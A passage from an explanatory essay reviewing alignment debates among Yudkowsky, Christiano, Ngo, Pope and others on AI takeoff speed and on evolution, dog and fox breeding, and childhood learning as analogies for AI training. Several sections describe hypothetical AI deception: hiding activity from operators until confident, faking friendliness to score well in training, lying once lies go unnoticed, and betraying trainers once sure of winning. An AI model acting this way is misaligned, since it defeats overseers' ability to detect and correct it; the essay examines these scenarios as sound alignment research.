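Yudkowsky used nuclear physics to illustrate why gradual improvement needn't have gradual effects. In a chain reaction, the number of neutrons changes by some factor each generation. Starting from a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. He noted that people had taken about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which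 is almost no time on the scale of evolution.

### The part played by culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined Christiano's explanation. He considered chimpanzees fairly good at general reasoning and social life, but very weak in the skills that pass on culture, such as language, imitation and teaching. This fits tests in which chimpanzees do nearly as well as young children on memory and simple physical problems, but much worse at learning by imitation.

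Ngo weighed three explanations for why other animals never acquired these skills. He gave 45% to Christiano's explanation that selection doesn't directly favor the skills. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners have to trust what they hear. But chimpanzees help one another in some ways, and a habit of sharing information could have started among relatives, so this obstacle may not have been great. Ngo still found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees some useful culture.

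He thought there was a 40% chance that culture isn't very useful to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that the value of culture rises very steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 attempts on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore produce a sudden accumulation of knowledge without any change in what selection favored. Computers already copy files without mistakes, so AI may have no such threshold for storing knowledge. But the same arithmetic applies to any system that has to get a long series of steps right.

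The remaining 15% went to the idea that cultural skills are too complex for an animal that doesn't already think well. If so, an AI might also acquire important skills quickly once it had the prerequisites, even if its makers had been rewarding those skills all along. So two of the three explanations favor abrupt gains in AI, and together they got slightly more than half of Ngo's probability. He described all these figures as very rough. (Pope later took a different lesson from cultural transmission.)

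Christiano also used culture as a precedent, telling Yudkowsky that the obvious prediction is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution when the two are about equally fast. Likewise, AI should take over AI research when it is roughly as fast as human researchers, and he saw no reason to expect it to be vastly faster then. Yudkowsky asked when exactly our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Neither named a date, and without one, human prehistory can't confirm Christiano's rule, although the rule still makes sense as a claim about AI.

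### Could developers miss a simple change?

People might notice a simple improvement even if natural selection failed to produce it for millions of years. Ngo doubted that they reliably would, and put only 30% probability on the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. He pointed out that researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. He also asked whether anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could do so much for chimpanzees.

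A late discovery may matter more in AI than in other fields, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. An idea that triples a system's score would add 20 points if researchers found it when the system scored 10, but 2,000 if they found it after more computing power had raised the score to 1,000. Other ideas only substitute for buying more computing power, and growing computing power would smooth out the effect of finding these late.

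Developers might also know what they want but be unable to reward it. Good scientific judgment is hard to score, so a laboratory may train a system on whatever it can measure and hope that the skills carry over. GPT-3 was trained to predict text and gained a range of other abilities as a result. In such a case, the developers' intentions don't make progress smooth, because the abilities they care about are again by-products.

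This is a serious weakness in Christiano's argument, but it affects single training runs more than it affects a whole industry. Companies that can't reward scientific judgment directly can still compare finished models and keep the one that does better science. They can also have people do the work that an incomplete AI can't, as Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky. Ngo ended up finding Christiano's explanation plausible but far from fully convincing.

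### Cheetahs and robots

When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 November, Yudkowsky said that on the surface, human evolution looked like one corporation winning the whole race with no competitors. Christiano preferred to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind, but he agreed that the extent of the victory fitted Yudkowsky's picture of AI better than his own. He didn't think we could learn much from this about companies, which can raise huge sums and hire many people to work together.

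Yudkowsky then imagined general intelligence as a substance called G that brains produce. A little G doesn't provide as much speed as a specialized body does. A thousand years ago, people still couldn't outpace cheetahs and falcons, and they needed a great deal of G before they could build anything faster. So an investor who wanted to improve cheetahs would have tried to copy falcons and ignored humans until very late. Companies might similarly invest heavily in specialized AI systems and neglect a general one until shortly before it could take over the world.

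Christiano followed the analogy but thought it concerned the wrong job. Outrunning a cheetah corresponds to an AI that works as a better robot. He cared about when AI could help *design* better robots, or better AI. Cheetahs have no designers whom early humans could have replaced, so evolution has no counterpart to this stage. A mediocre general AI might be a poor robot and still be extremely valuable in research. An AI that replaced robot designers sounded to Yudkowsky like something that would arrive when the world was about to end, or had already ended.

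Evolution had no designers, which is a good reason not to infer from the cheetahs that investment will come late. But the reply also depends on early AI systems being good at research before they are good enough to escape control, and the history of animals can't establish that.

Christiano also made the bolder claim that a human brain in a large animal's body, once adapted to it, would beat the ordinary animal without tools, because human brains are so good at controlling movement. If he was right, human intelligence was useful long before anyone built machines. Yudkowsky found this view strange. He thought a human in an elephant's body might win after some practice, but pointed out that unarmed humans in their own bodies do badly against chimpanzees and elephants. Christiano admitted that he knew little about animal movement and might change his mind, so the claim is hardly evidence for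 either side.

### What each man expected from AI

According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology and only needed steady scaling. He expected coding assistants to go from bad to slightly less bad, and to speed up programming considerably before anything catastrophic happened. He suggested that revenue from Codex, a coding model, might quickly reach some amount under $10 million a year and then double annually.

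Christiano expected a fairly smooth change even at the point where AI catches up with people. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year and AI produces 25, then 50, 100 and 200. The total goes from 125 to 150, 200 and 300. It grows faster each year, by 20%, 33% and then 50%, but nothing special happens in the year when the two contributions are equal. Later, AI progress might double in speed after a year, again after six months and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only two years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson had expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. The gradual change Christiano described is much faster than that.

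Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep even impressive systems from transforming the economy, so a company that built a true self-driving car might still lack permission to sell it when the world ended. He also thought the decisive system might come from a neglected part of the field. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Christiano said that jumps happen where few people have been trying. He attributed AlphaGo's sudden progress at Go to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and he expected crowded, well-funded competition long before AI could transform the world.

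These views were hard to bet on, because Yudkowsky's allowed for smooth progress until the end. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who allows for so many outcomes shouldn't claim credit when a surprise happens. A few days later, in "Christiano and Yudkowsky," Christiano proposed measuring how well AI could advance AI research without human input. Yudkowsky compared such questions to asking for a forecast of global warming based on *Homo erectus*.

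The two views had one small test. On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from just 100,000 frames, and said that if the result was as large as it looked, it would falsify Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time. He had in mind a gain of ten to a hundred times over earlier programs. A reader estimated the gain at about four times. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary software progress, and later that month he conceded the point to Christiano, though both said the size of the gain wasn't settled. One game-playing program is little evidence about the approach to human-level AI, but the more definite prediction came from Christiano's view, and it held up.

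Christiano wasn't certain that progress would stay gradual. In a discussion with readers, he gave about a 30% chance to the economy doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagined.

### Smooth progress towards the wrong goals

In the same discussion, Christiano said he was predicting fairly continuous growth in AI performance, not that AI was safe or even that the danger would emerge gradually. His objection explains why technology could appear suddenly in a species that selection had never rewarded for it. It doesn't explain why people don't want inclusive genetic fitness, which was the criterion the whole time. The forager who always picks the sweetest food could get steadily better at finding it without ever coming to care about nutrition.

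Sotala applied a similar idea to goals when he traced the mixture of human drives to changes in what selection favored. But that claim is separate from Christiano's objection about abrupt gains, because developers could reward usefulness throughout training, see it rise steadily and still get a system that cares about approval.

Yudkowsky also set aside part of the human precedent when he said on 4 November that he often had to explain why human kindness doesn't imply that an AI would be nearly as kind. Each man therefore needed a reason to think that the features of human evolution he relied on would carry over to AI. A reason to expect similarly fast gains in capability wouldn't necessarily be a reason to expect similar goals.

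However, an AI's goals can affect how sudden a disaster looks. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one certain of hiding everything could act. An AI's skill at hiding might therefore improve smoothly while its behavior changed all at once. He expected that before this change, a weaker system would start avoiding some actions its operators would recognize as bad, and that the operators would be pleased with it.

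## Selective breeding as the closer comparison: Christiano's objection about deliberate training

Christiano's objection about chimpanzees concerned how fast AI abilities will rise, but a year later he made another that also applies to goals. Christiano (2022), *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, was partly a response to *AGI Ruin*. It listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement, and gave no arguments for most of the disagreements. One was that natural selection is "a relatively weak analogy for ML training", above all because people can deliberately shape the training. He thought animal breeding would be a better comparison, and that it suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

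A farmer who wants gentle cattle decides which animals have calves. An AI company similarly decides which text a model learns from and which answers earn a reward. Byrnes's demigod also chose what she wanted, but she left after one round of testing, whereas a breeder looks at every generation.

Christiano accepted that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants reward. This weakens the breeding comparison less than it might seem to. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a later post in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that dogs don't try to maximize their genetic fitness either, and that owners don't mind. People kept the dogs that behaved well around them, so the breeding should be judged by how well dogs behave.

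### Humans bred for friendliness

Christiano imagined a program that bred people for friendliness and corrigibility. He thought the people it produced would quite likely have both traits "up through the current distribution of human behavior", which seems to mean across the range of behavior people show today. If the smartest of the still-friendly people ran the program continuously and carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

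Christiano did expect a limit, but a distant one. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research a great deal before they become catastrophically dangerous, so a method that eventually fails could still last long enough to help people find a better one.

Christiano gave no evidence for either forecast. One reader, who agreed with almost everything else in the post, was pretty uncertain what would happen to the bred humans. Another offered a reason for optimism. Altruistic people often want to become more altruistic, and domineering people more domineering, so people bred for friendliness might strengthen the trait themselves if they had the means. There are exceptions, since few anxious people want more anxiety. But people tend to be glad they are friendly, and a trait people want to keep should survive new circumstances better than a mere habit.

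### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the result of one round of breeding with a short formula:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a trait's average among the animals chosen as parents and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response, R, is how far the average moves in the next generation.

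Suppose a population of foxes averages 40 out of 100 on a test of friendliness towards people, and the breeder chooses parents that average 60. S is then 20. With a heritability of 0.35, R is 0.35 × 20 = 7, so the next generation averages 47. The offspring don't reach 60 because many of the chosen parents owed part of their score to upbringing or luck. If the breeder keeps S at 20 and the heritability stays the same, the average rises to 54 in the second generation and 61 in the third.

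Breeding can't improve a trait unless the animals have inherited differences in it, and a breeder who has used up those differences must wait for new mutations. Gradient descent doesn't have to wait, because it calculates how to change each weight. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent should therefore be much better than breeding at removing unwanted behavior, such as a dog's attacks on strangers. AI developers do seem able to raise a score more precisely than breeders can.

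### The farm foxes

The best-known attempt to breed an animal for friendliness used foxes, though Christiano doesn't mention it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters tested each pup monthly, from the age of one month to about six months, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They typically allowed no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females to breed. They didn't train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people so that any change would be genetic.

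Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described the results in 1999. The friendliest foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 40 years and 30 to 35 generations. She attributed about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to the experimenter to genetics, and the example takes its heritability from that estimate. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer.

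Belyaev's foxes are good evidence that people can produce a behavioral trait by consistently selecting for it. Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. The foxes support him on that, since Belyaev didn't need a definition of friendliness to breed for it. Breeders can select for a trait they recognize but can't define.

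It is less clear how much the foxes had to change. In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced their ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already tame, and some already had the white patches later made famous as a by-product of the Siberian experiment. Trut and two colleagues replied that Belyaev's tame foxes were very different from the Canadian ones. Trut had acknowledged in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

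The dispute weakens the popular story that Belyaev turned a wild animal into a pet within a few decades, though it doesn't cast doubt on the rise in the share of friendly foxes. He may mostly have made an existing tendency more common. This could make the foxes a closer match for AI. A language model that has only learned to predict text can already imitate both kind and cruel people. Its developers then try to make the kind behavior dominant, and they may not have to create it from nothing.

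### Behavior the breeder can see

The fox experimenters scored how a fox reacted to a hand at its cage. They had no way to test what the fox would do with power over people, which is the main question about an AI, though it hardly makes sense for a fox.

A breeder's test score can also mix two traits. Suppose it is the sum of real friendliness and a knack for looking friendly when a person is near, and that animals inherit the two independently. The breeder again chooses parents that score 20 points above average.

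| Variation in scores from inherited friendliness | Variation from inherited knack | Gain in friendliness | Gain in knack | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 25% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The breeder sees a gain of 7 points in both cases, and would need a different test, such as a hidden camera, to tell them apart. The second row is far-fetched for foxes, because a fox doesn't know that friendly foxes get to breed. But an AI that understands its own training could know which behavior the training favors.

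Christiano partly agreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote that above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would score well in training, because scoring well is how an AI keeps its influence over the world. But he thought researchers could study this kind of deception before it became dangerous and, once they had solved it, go on to study whatever other problems it had been hiding.

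Yudkowsky called Christiano's post a solid contribution. Years later, a reader asked for MIRI's answer to the breeding argument after failing to find one in the online resources for the book's fourth chapter. A MIRI staff member replied, stressing that the reply was a personal view.

The staff member replied with the example of a tiger's coat, which is bright orange to us but hides the tiger from deer and other prey because they can hardly tell orange from green. Selection shaped only what the prey's eyes could detect. The staff member expected AI training to have similar blind spots, which nobody would notice until they mattered, and added that breeders get such surprises even with familiar animals, such as bulldogs and pugs, which have trouble breathing. An AI can differ from its makers' expectations in many more ways than a dog bred for a new trait, which is still a dog in most respects.

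The reader answered that developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak English. There is also evidence that gradient descent favors simple rules, so the features that nobody tests won't vary at random. This correction is sound, but a simple rule isn't necessarily the intended one. "Pick the sweetest food" is simpler than "pick the most nutritious", and following it harmed the forager. The outcome depends on whether the simplest rule that fits the training is the one the developers intended, and we can't learn that from the examples of tigers and pugs.

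The pugs do illustrate another danger, which is that being able to choose the criterion doesn't help much if people choose badly. Breeders got the flat faces that buyers liked. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* describes something similar in chatbots, which can confirm a distressed user's delusions because their makers also trained them to be enjoyable to talk to.

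### Animals that outgrow their breeders

No breeder has produced an animal more capable than people. If a dog turns vicious, its owner can restrain it, and the breeder can stop breeding its parents. Selective breeding has therefore never tested the situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

Christiano's thought experiment tries to deal with this by letting the breeders improve along with those they breed. He also denied that AI training involves a sudden leap from low intelligence to high. He wrote that the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. On this view, the supervisors never have to judge a system vastly cleverer than any they have dealt with before.

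One commenter accepted that training could be continuous but thought this missed the relevant change, from cooperation to betrayal. An AI that would betray people only once it was confident of winning would give its trainers no earlier betrayals to correct. Trainers could stage situations in which betrayal appears safe, but this works only if the AI can't tell the staged situations from real ones.

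The scheme also relies on each generation of breeders being trustworthy. If each has a 99% chance of producing successors as friendly as itself, the chance that 50 handovers all go well is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 99.9% chance at each step, the overall chance is about 95%. Careful breeders might notice a bad step and reverse it, which would improve these odds, but an untrustworthy generation would have no reason to do so once it was in charge.

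Christiano's optimistic forecast describes what breeders could achieve if they took the time to be careful, but he didn't expect people to have much time and doubted that the world would be so patient. In the same post he agreed that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority over a few years. He also agreed that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it.

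Dogs raise a further worry about what selective breeding would produce. They have lived alongside people for thousands of years and have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* finds this somewhat reassuring but doubts that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe. It might replace people with ideal owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could, because its affection, though real, would be for something that people only partly resemble.

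The post adds that anyone breeding dogs towards superintelligence would also have many generations in which to improve the dogs' goals. This is Christiano's condition again, and it applies to AI only if developers stop to check a system's goals as its abilities grow.

### Starting from a fox and starting from a network

Every breeding program starts with an animal that already has much in common with its breeder. Foxes, like people, care for their young and form bonds. Belyaev could change how readily foxes were friendly to humans, but he didn't have to create their capacity for friendliness. Christiano's hypothetical program starts with even more in common, because it begins with humans.

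Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI has this advantage. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, argues that love and friendship depended on particular features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks. Current AIs learn by imitating human text and solving artificial problems, not by living in hunter-gatherer bands whose members must cooperate, compete and find mates. Yudkowsky and Soares add that recreating those conditions in training almost certainly wouldn't help, since even evolution would give different results if it were rerun from about the level of a jellyfish.

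This is a good argument against hoping that kindness will appear by itself in a simulated tribe. It is weaker against Christiano's objection, because a breeder who wants gentle dogs rewards gentleness directly, without recreating the conditions that first produced it, and an AI company can do the same. But the argument does show why success with foxes may not carry over to AI. Foxes are closely related to us, which is a reason to think that something like friendliness causes a fox's friendly behavior, whereas a network may produce the same behavior in a very different way.

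### Differences that a solution could use

A commenter on a 2022 post by Soares argued more generally that AI will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ from it in others, and that any solution to alignment will have to exploit at least one of the differences. The commenter concluded that you can't tell from the human example alone whether a proposal makes good use of a difference.

If training an AI were like natural selection in every respect that matters, the AI's goals would diverge from the training criterion as human goals diverged from fitness. A method that works must therefore differ from natural selection somewhere. Humans didn't end up wanting fitness, but that is true whether or not a given method works, so a critic who uses the human case against a particular proposal has to show that the proposal's differences from evolution don't help.

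Under Christiano's proposal, unlike in natural selection, people choose the criterion and keep checking the result as the system's abilities grow. The fox experiment suggests that choosing the criterion helps a good deal. The value of checking is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the checkers can recognize a bad motive in a system that may know it is being examined. A laboratory that trained a system hard for profit and never examined its motives would lose most of both advantages, and natural selection would be a fairer comparison for it than selective breeding.

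Yudkowsky's argument still gives people a reason to distrust any plan whose only support is that the training criterion sounds good.

The same commenter asked Soares what he considered the biggest differences between human evolution and building an AI, and whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing an intelligence.

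## Learning within a lifetime: Pope's objection and the replies

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than human evolution. In two essays from 2023, he argued that natural selection only shapes how a creature learns, and the creature then gets its values from its own experience. AI training changes what a system has learned, so he compares it to the learning within a single lifetime. In a footnote, he calls being more informative than evolution "a stupidly low bar", and he doesn't claim that lifetimes tell us very much about AI.

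### The sharp left turn

Pope was answering the version of the 2021 argument that Soares gave in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicted that some team will eventually have an AI that starts to work well far outside its training and masters subjects like bioengineering and psychology. He expected its good behavior to fail at the same time, and called this a "sharp left turn". He again cited human evolution as the precedent.

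Soares explained the difference with the asymmetry he had described to Shah. He now compared good thinking to a well that training pushes a system into, and said there was no similar well around the goals its makers prefer. He added that he wasn't talking about self-improvement, since humans outdid the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

He expected some readers to object that humans won through "the invention of culture", and chose not to argue the point. Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is a detailed version of that objection. It later won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and the prize led to several long replies.

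### Which part of a person corresponds to an AI's weights?

Pope's other essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), responds to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. It matches the parts of a human learner with the parts of an AI:

| What it does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
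| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies this to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes a model's weights. Genes wire up a few behaviors directly, such as pulling a hand back from a hot stove. They also influence a person's values by determining which experiences feel rewarding. But Pope thinks people learn most of their values, so selection could shape those values toward fitness only very indirectly. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff.

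On the rough assumption that a brain updates what it has learned once per second, each person goes through about 800 million updates in a 25-year generation, during which selection takes one step. Pope assumes two updates per second and a 20-year generation, and gets about 1.2 billion. Training GPT-3 took roughly 100,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights directly.

These figures show how rarely selection acts. If a boy starts to want something that is bad for his fitness, selection can't correct him and can only make his genes slightly rarer in the next generation, whereas engineers can examine a network after any step and change what it is learning. The figures can't show which learner takes in more, because nobody knows how to count a brain's updates, and one step of GPT-3's training used far more text than a person reads in a second.

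Pope concludes that the step from the ancestral environment to the modern one is not an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. Nobody alive today grew up as a forager on the ancient savannah and then moved to a city. Modern people are new learners, with nearly the same genes as their ancestors but trained on different experiences. Similarly, if one copy of a program is trained on French text and another on Japanese text, each will write the language it was trained on, and nobody would say that the French one had failed to generalize.

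This is a serious objection to both halves of the argument from evolution. Rocket engineers could reach the Moon because they had spent years studying physics, not because foraging skills happened to extend that far. Pope makes this point too, saying that human abilities became broad because science kept extending what people could learn from. If he is right, human history is equally poor evidence that abilities generalize far beyond training and that goals fail to.

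A lifetime of learning doesn't necessarily give people the goals it trains them for. Pope points out that brains are constantly trained to predict what they are about to see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. He later admitted that this was a little overstated, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. But he still thinks that training a network on a criterion almost never makes it want that criterion, which is close to what Yudkowsky told Ngo. This doesn't alarm Pope. He thinks a GPT model predicts text as water runs downhill, without looking for clever ways to do more of it, and that developers don't need the model to love its training criterion as long as the training gives it decent habits.

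The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't find Pope's account of separate learners comforting. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he wrote that if humans are fresh versions of the system, then a system's values depend heavily on the details of its training. AI companies will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques, so he saw no reason to expect the values to come out the same each time. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else a system's values could come from. Both men have a point. Pope attributes the danger to the quality of each training run rather than to a general law about optimization, and people can improve training but can also do it badly.

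Yudkowsky himself replied briefly in the comments on the podcast essay, asking which single point was strongest and suggesting that critics respond to an item from *AGI Ruin* instead of an unrehearsed podcast. Pope answered that he had already done so seven months earlier, with the item about humans and inclusive genetic fitness. He asked Yudkowsky to respond to the part about evolution, but the exchange that followed was about whether current AI improves itself.

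In 2025 the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared evolution with AI developers instead of with gradient descent. It describes developers as playing the role of natural selection, not of an engineer, because they force a system to stumble around until it behaves as required and don't know what produces the behavior. Pope had already rejected this comparison in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, saying that what leads programmers to choose a training method has little in common with anything that drives evolution. Developers do know much less about their systems than engineers usually know about machines, which is a reason for caution whether or not evolution resembles developers.

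### Ice cream and the cases nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky repeated his ice cream example on the podcast, and *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* explains the steps in it. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so selection built brain circuits that reward eating these nutrients. When a modern child tries ice cream, the circuits respond, and the child becomes more inclined to look for it again. Companies then make money by designing foods that activate the circuits as strongly as possible.

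In this account, the child must be rewarded for eating ice cream before the preference can form. Pope's lesson for AI is therefore "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this may not be easy, since developers often train a system with a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

The advice works well for cases that developers have anticipated. The forager who always picked the sweetest food came to harm because ice cream appeared after selection had shaped her. A developer can include ice cream in training and score each choice by its nutrition. Ice cream then scores 2 and fruit 9, so a learner that tries both will soon prefer fruit.

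Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In Alexander and Yudkowsky, a follow-up to the 2021 conversations, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked what would happen if someone trained an AI to play the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky expected the training to remove any drive that made the AI play worse during training. He also said that developers might get away with training a general AI this way, up to about human level, but only if the training environment matched the real one exactly, nothing the AI did there could kill its operators, and the loss captured everything they wanted. He knew of no task that met these conditions and would save the world from other people's AI.

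So the two disagree mainly about cases that are missing from the training. Suppose the developers penalize ice cream, and a chemist later invents a delicious sweetener with no food value. A learner that has come to avoid cold, creamy desserts will eat the sweetener, and one that has come to avoid anything without nourishment won't, even though both got perfect scores on ice cream. Pope expects the effects of training to spread to similar actions in similar circumstances, so he would presumably expect the penalty to cover milkshakes as well. That seems reasonable, but it gives less assurance about a bad action unlike anything in the training.

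His account offers one more reason for hope. If developers stop training a system before they release it, the system gets no reward for new kinds of bad behavior, so it can't develop a preference for them as the child did. However, an existing preference may be enough to cause such behavior. A person who likes sweet things can order an unfamiliar dessert from its description on a menu. A system that plans could likewise choose a new action because it expects the action to lead to something it already values.

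One reader asked Pope where we would find a system that tastes ice cream, realizes that it shouldn't get a reward for this, and overrides the reward. Without such a system, people have to notice the problem. If there are 1,000 kinds of bad action and developers foresee 99% of them, they miss ten. If the system is weak, they will learn about these from complaints and can add them to the next round of training. But a system powerful enough to do something irreversible might, through even one of the ten, cause harm that more training can't undo.

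A commenter on *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* thought that Yudkowsky would tell basically the same story about ice cream as Pope. That seems right. Pope explains how a known failure came about and how to avoid repeating it, but Yudkowsky worries that we won't get a second chance after a failure.

### Learning not to steal

If lifetimes are the right comparison, it is encouraging that most children grow up to be reasonably decent. In Alexander and Yudkowsky, Alexander described a child whose parents punish stealing. The child could learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Most people seem to learn the first lesson at least in part, and a few would keep to it even if they had absolute power. Alexander asked why an AI shouldn't do the same.

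Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for making fur, and an animal needs more inborn machinery to grow fur in response to cold than to grow it regardless. He thinks punishment and kindness work on children in a similar way, by triggering the assembly of parts that human genes supply. Other minds don't have these parts, so the same upbringing wouldn't have the same effect on them.

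Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, in which a five-year-old tries both rules, "never steal" and "steal only when it's safe". The child is bad at judging when it's safe and keeps getting punished, so the brain settles on never stealing and doesn't reconsider later.

To put his suggestion into numbers, suppose a stolen cookie is worth 1 and a punishment -5, and the child steals only when it feels safe.

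| How often the child is wrong about being safe | Average result of each theft | Rule that does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 | Never steal |
| 1 time in 6 | 0.83 × 1 − 0.17 × 5 = about 0 | Neither |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 | Steal when it seems safe |

A clumsy thief learns honesty, but stays honest only if the rule has become fixed by the time the thief is skilled. Gradient descent, however, keeps adjusting a model as it becomes more skilled. If more than about five in six of the model's lies start to go unnoticed, further training would favor lying. On this account, developers should teach honesty early, and they would have to either keep catching lies or stop training before the model gets good at lying.

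Yudkowsky disagreed that the suggestion described children. He said that the Soviet Union had tried to raise a New Soviet Human through training and got ordinary humans, because nothing in human genes corresponded to the new type. He also mentioned the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to find out if a rule is being broken. People do much better when the rule is about cheating than when it is about letters and numbers. The usual explanation, which psychologists still dispute, is that humans have an inborn talent for detecting cheaters.

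The Soviet example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Soviet schools worked against drives children already had, and they controlled only part of each child's life. A network at the start of training has no such drives, and its developers choose nearly everything it learns from, so it might be easier to shape than a child. But it also lacks the inborn sympathy that often offsets a bad upbringing, so it has less protection against mistakes in training.

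Yudkowsky then estimated how much space these inborn parts could take up. He began with the 750 megabytes of the human genome, discarded 90% as junk, and guessed that a tenth of the remainder deals with the wiring of the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. With so little room, selection had to build new abilities out of old ones, with little new genetic information. He said that people already predicted each other by having their own brains imitate the other person's, so a very simple addition could make them feel some of what they imagined the other person feeling. For example, someone who sees a rock land on another person's foot winces. Sharing feelings in this way helped our ancestors exchange favors.

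Alexander wondered if engineers could copy the brain's design even though they can't repeat its evolution. He asked whether a machine with the same size and structure as a brain would turn out the same if it had the same experiences. He had expected the answer to be yes almost by definition, but Yudkowsky thought it was obviously no if the machine learned by gradient descent, because a person's experiences aren't in the right format for it. Alexander eventually decided he had been mixing up two levels. In humans, evolution and childhood learning happen at different times and through different methods, whereas in an AI a single process does both.

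Pope bases his objection on almost the same distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that evolution prepared children over a very long time to turn punishment into conscience, and that no one has prepared an AI this way. Pope argues that the separation between the levels explains why selection failed to give people the goal of fitness, and that an AI's developers don't face that limitation. He also argues that developers can more easily instill a tendency when more data demonstrates it, and that there is a vast amount of writing by and about people who behave decently. A child may need inborn help because it sees so few examples. We can't learn from children whether a great many examples can replace that help, since no child has ever read trillions of words.

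In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genetic bottleneck left natural selection no room for a complete guide to lying, and that our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Actually being honest was a simple way to look honest. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for that solution. The argument resembles Alexander's story of the five-year-old, with a species in place of the child. It gives a good reason why an AI needn't become honest in the way that humans did. But a network with room for a guide to lying won't necessarily learn one unless something in training favors it, such as rewards for lies that its trainers miss.

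### Why did human abilities jump?

Pope accepts that human abilities rose abruptly and attributes the rise to culture. Because of the genetic bottleneck, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass on some of what they had learned. Learning within a lifetime is so much faster than selection that passing on even a small part of what each generation learned greatly increased human abilities.

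Suppose that selection adds 1 unit of ability to a species in each generation, and that every animal learns 1 million units during its life but loses them when it dies. After 1,000 generations, the species has accumulated 1,000 units. If culture then starts to preserve one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, or 100 units, the species gains 100 units through its genes and 10,000 through culture over the next 100 generations. Its ability rises suddenly, although no individual brain has become better at learning. Pope makes a similar calculation with his own figures and finds that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

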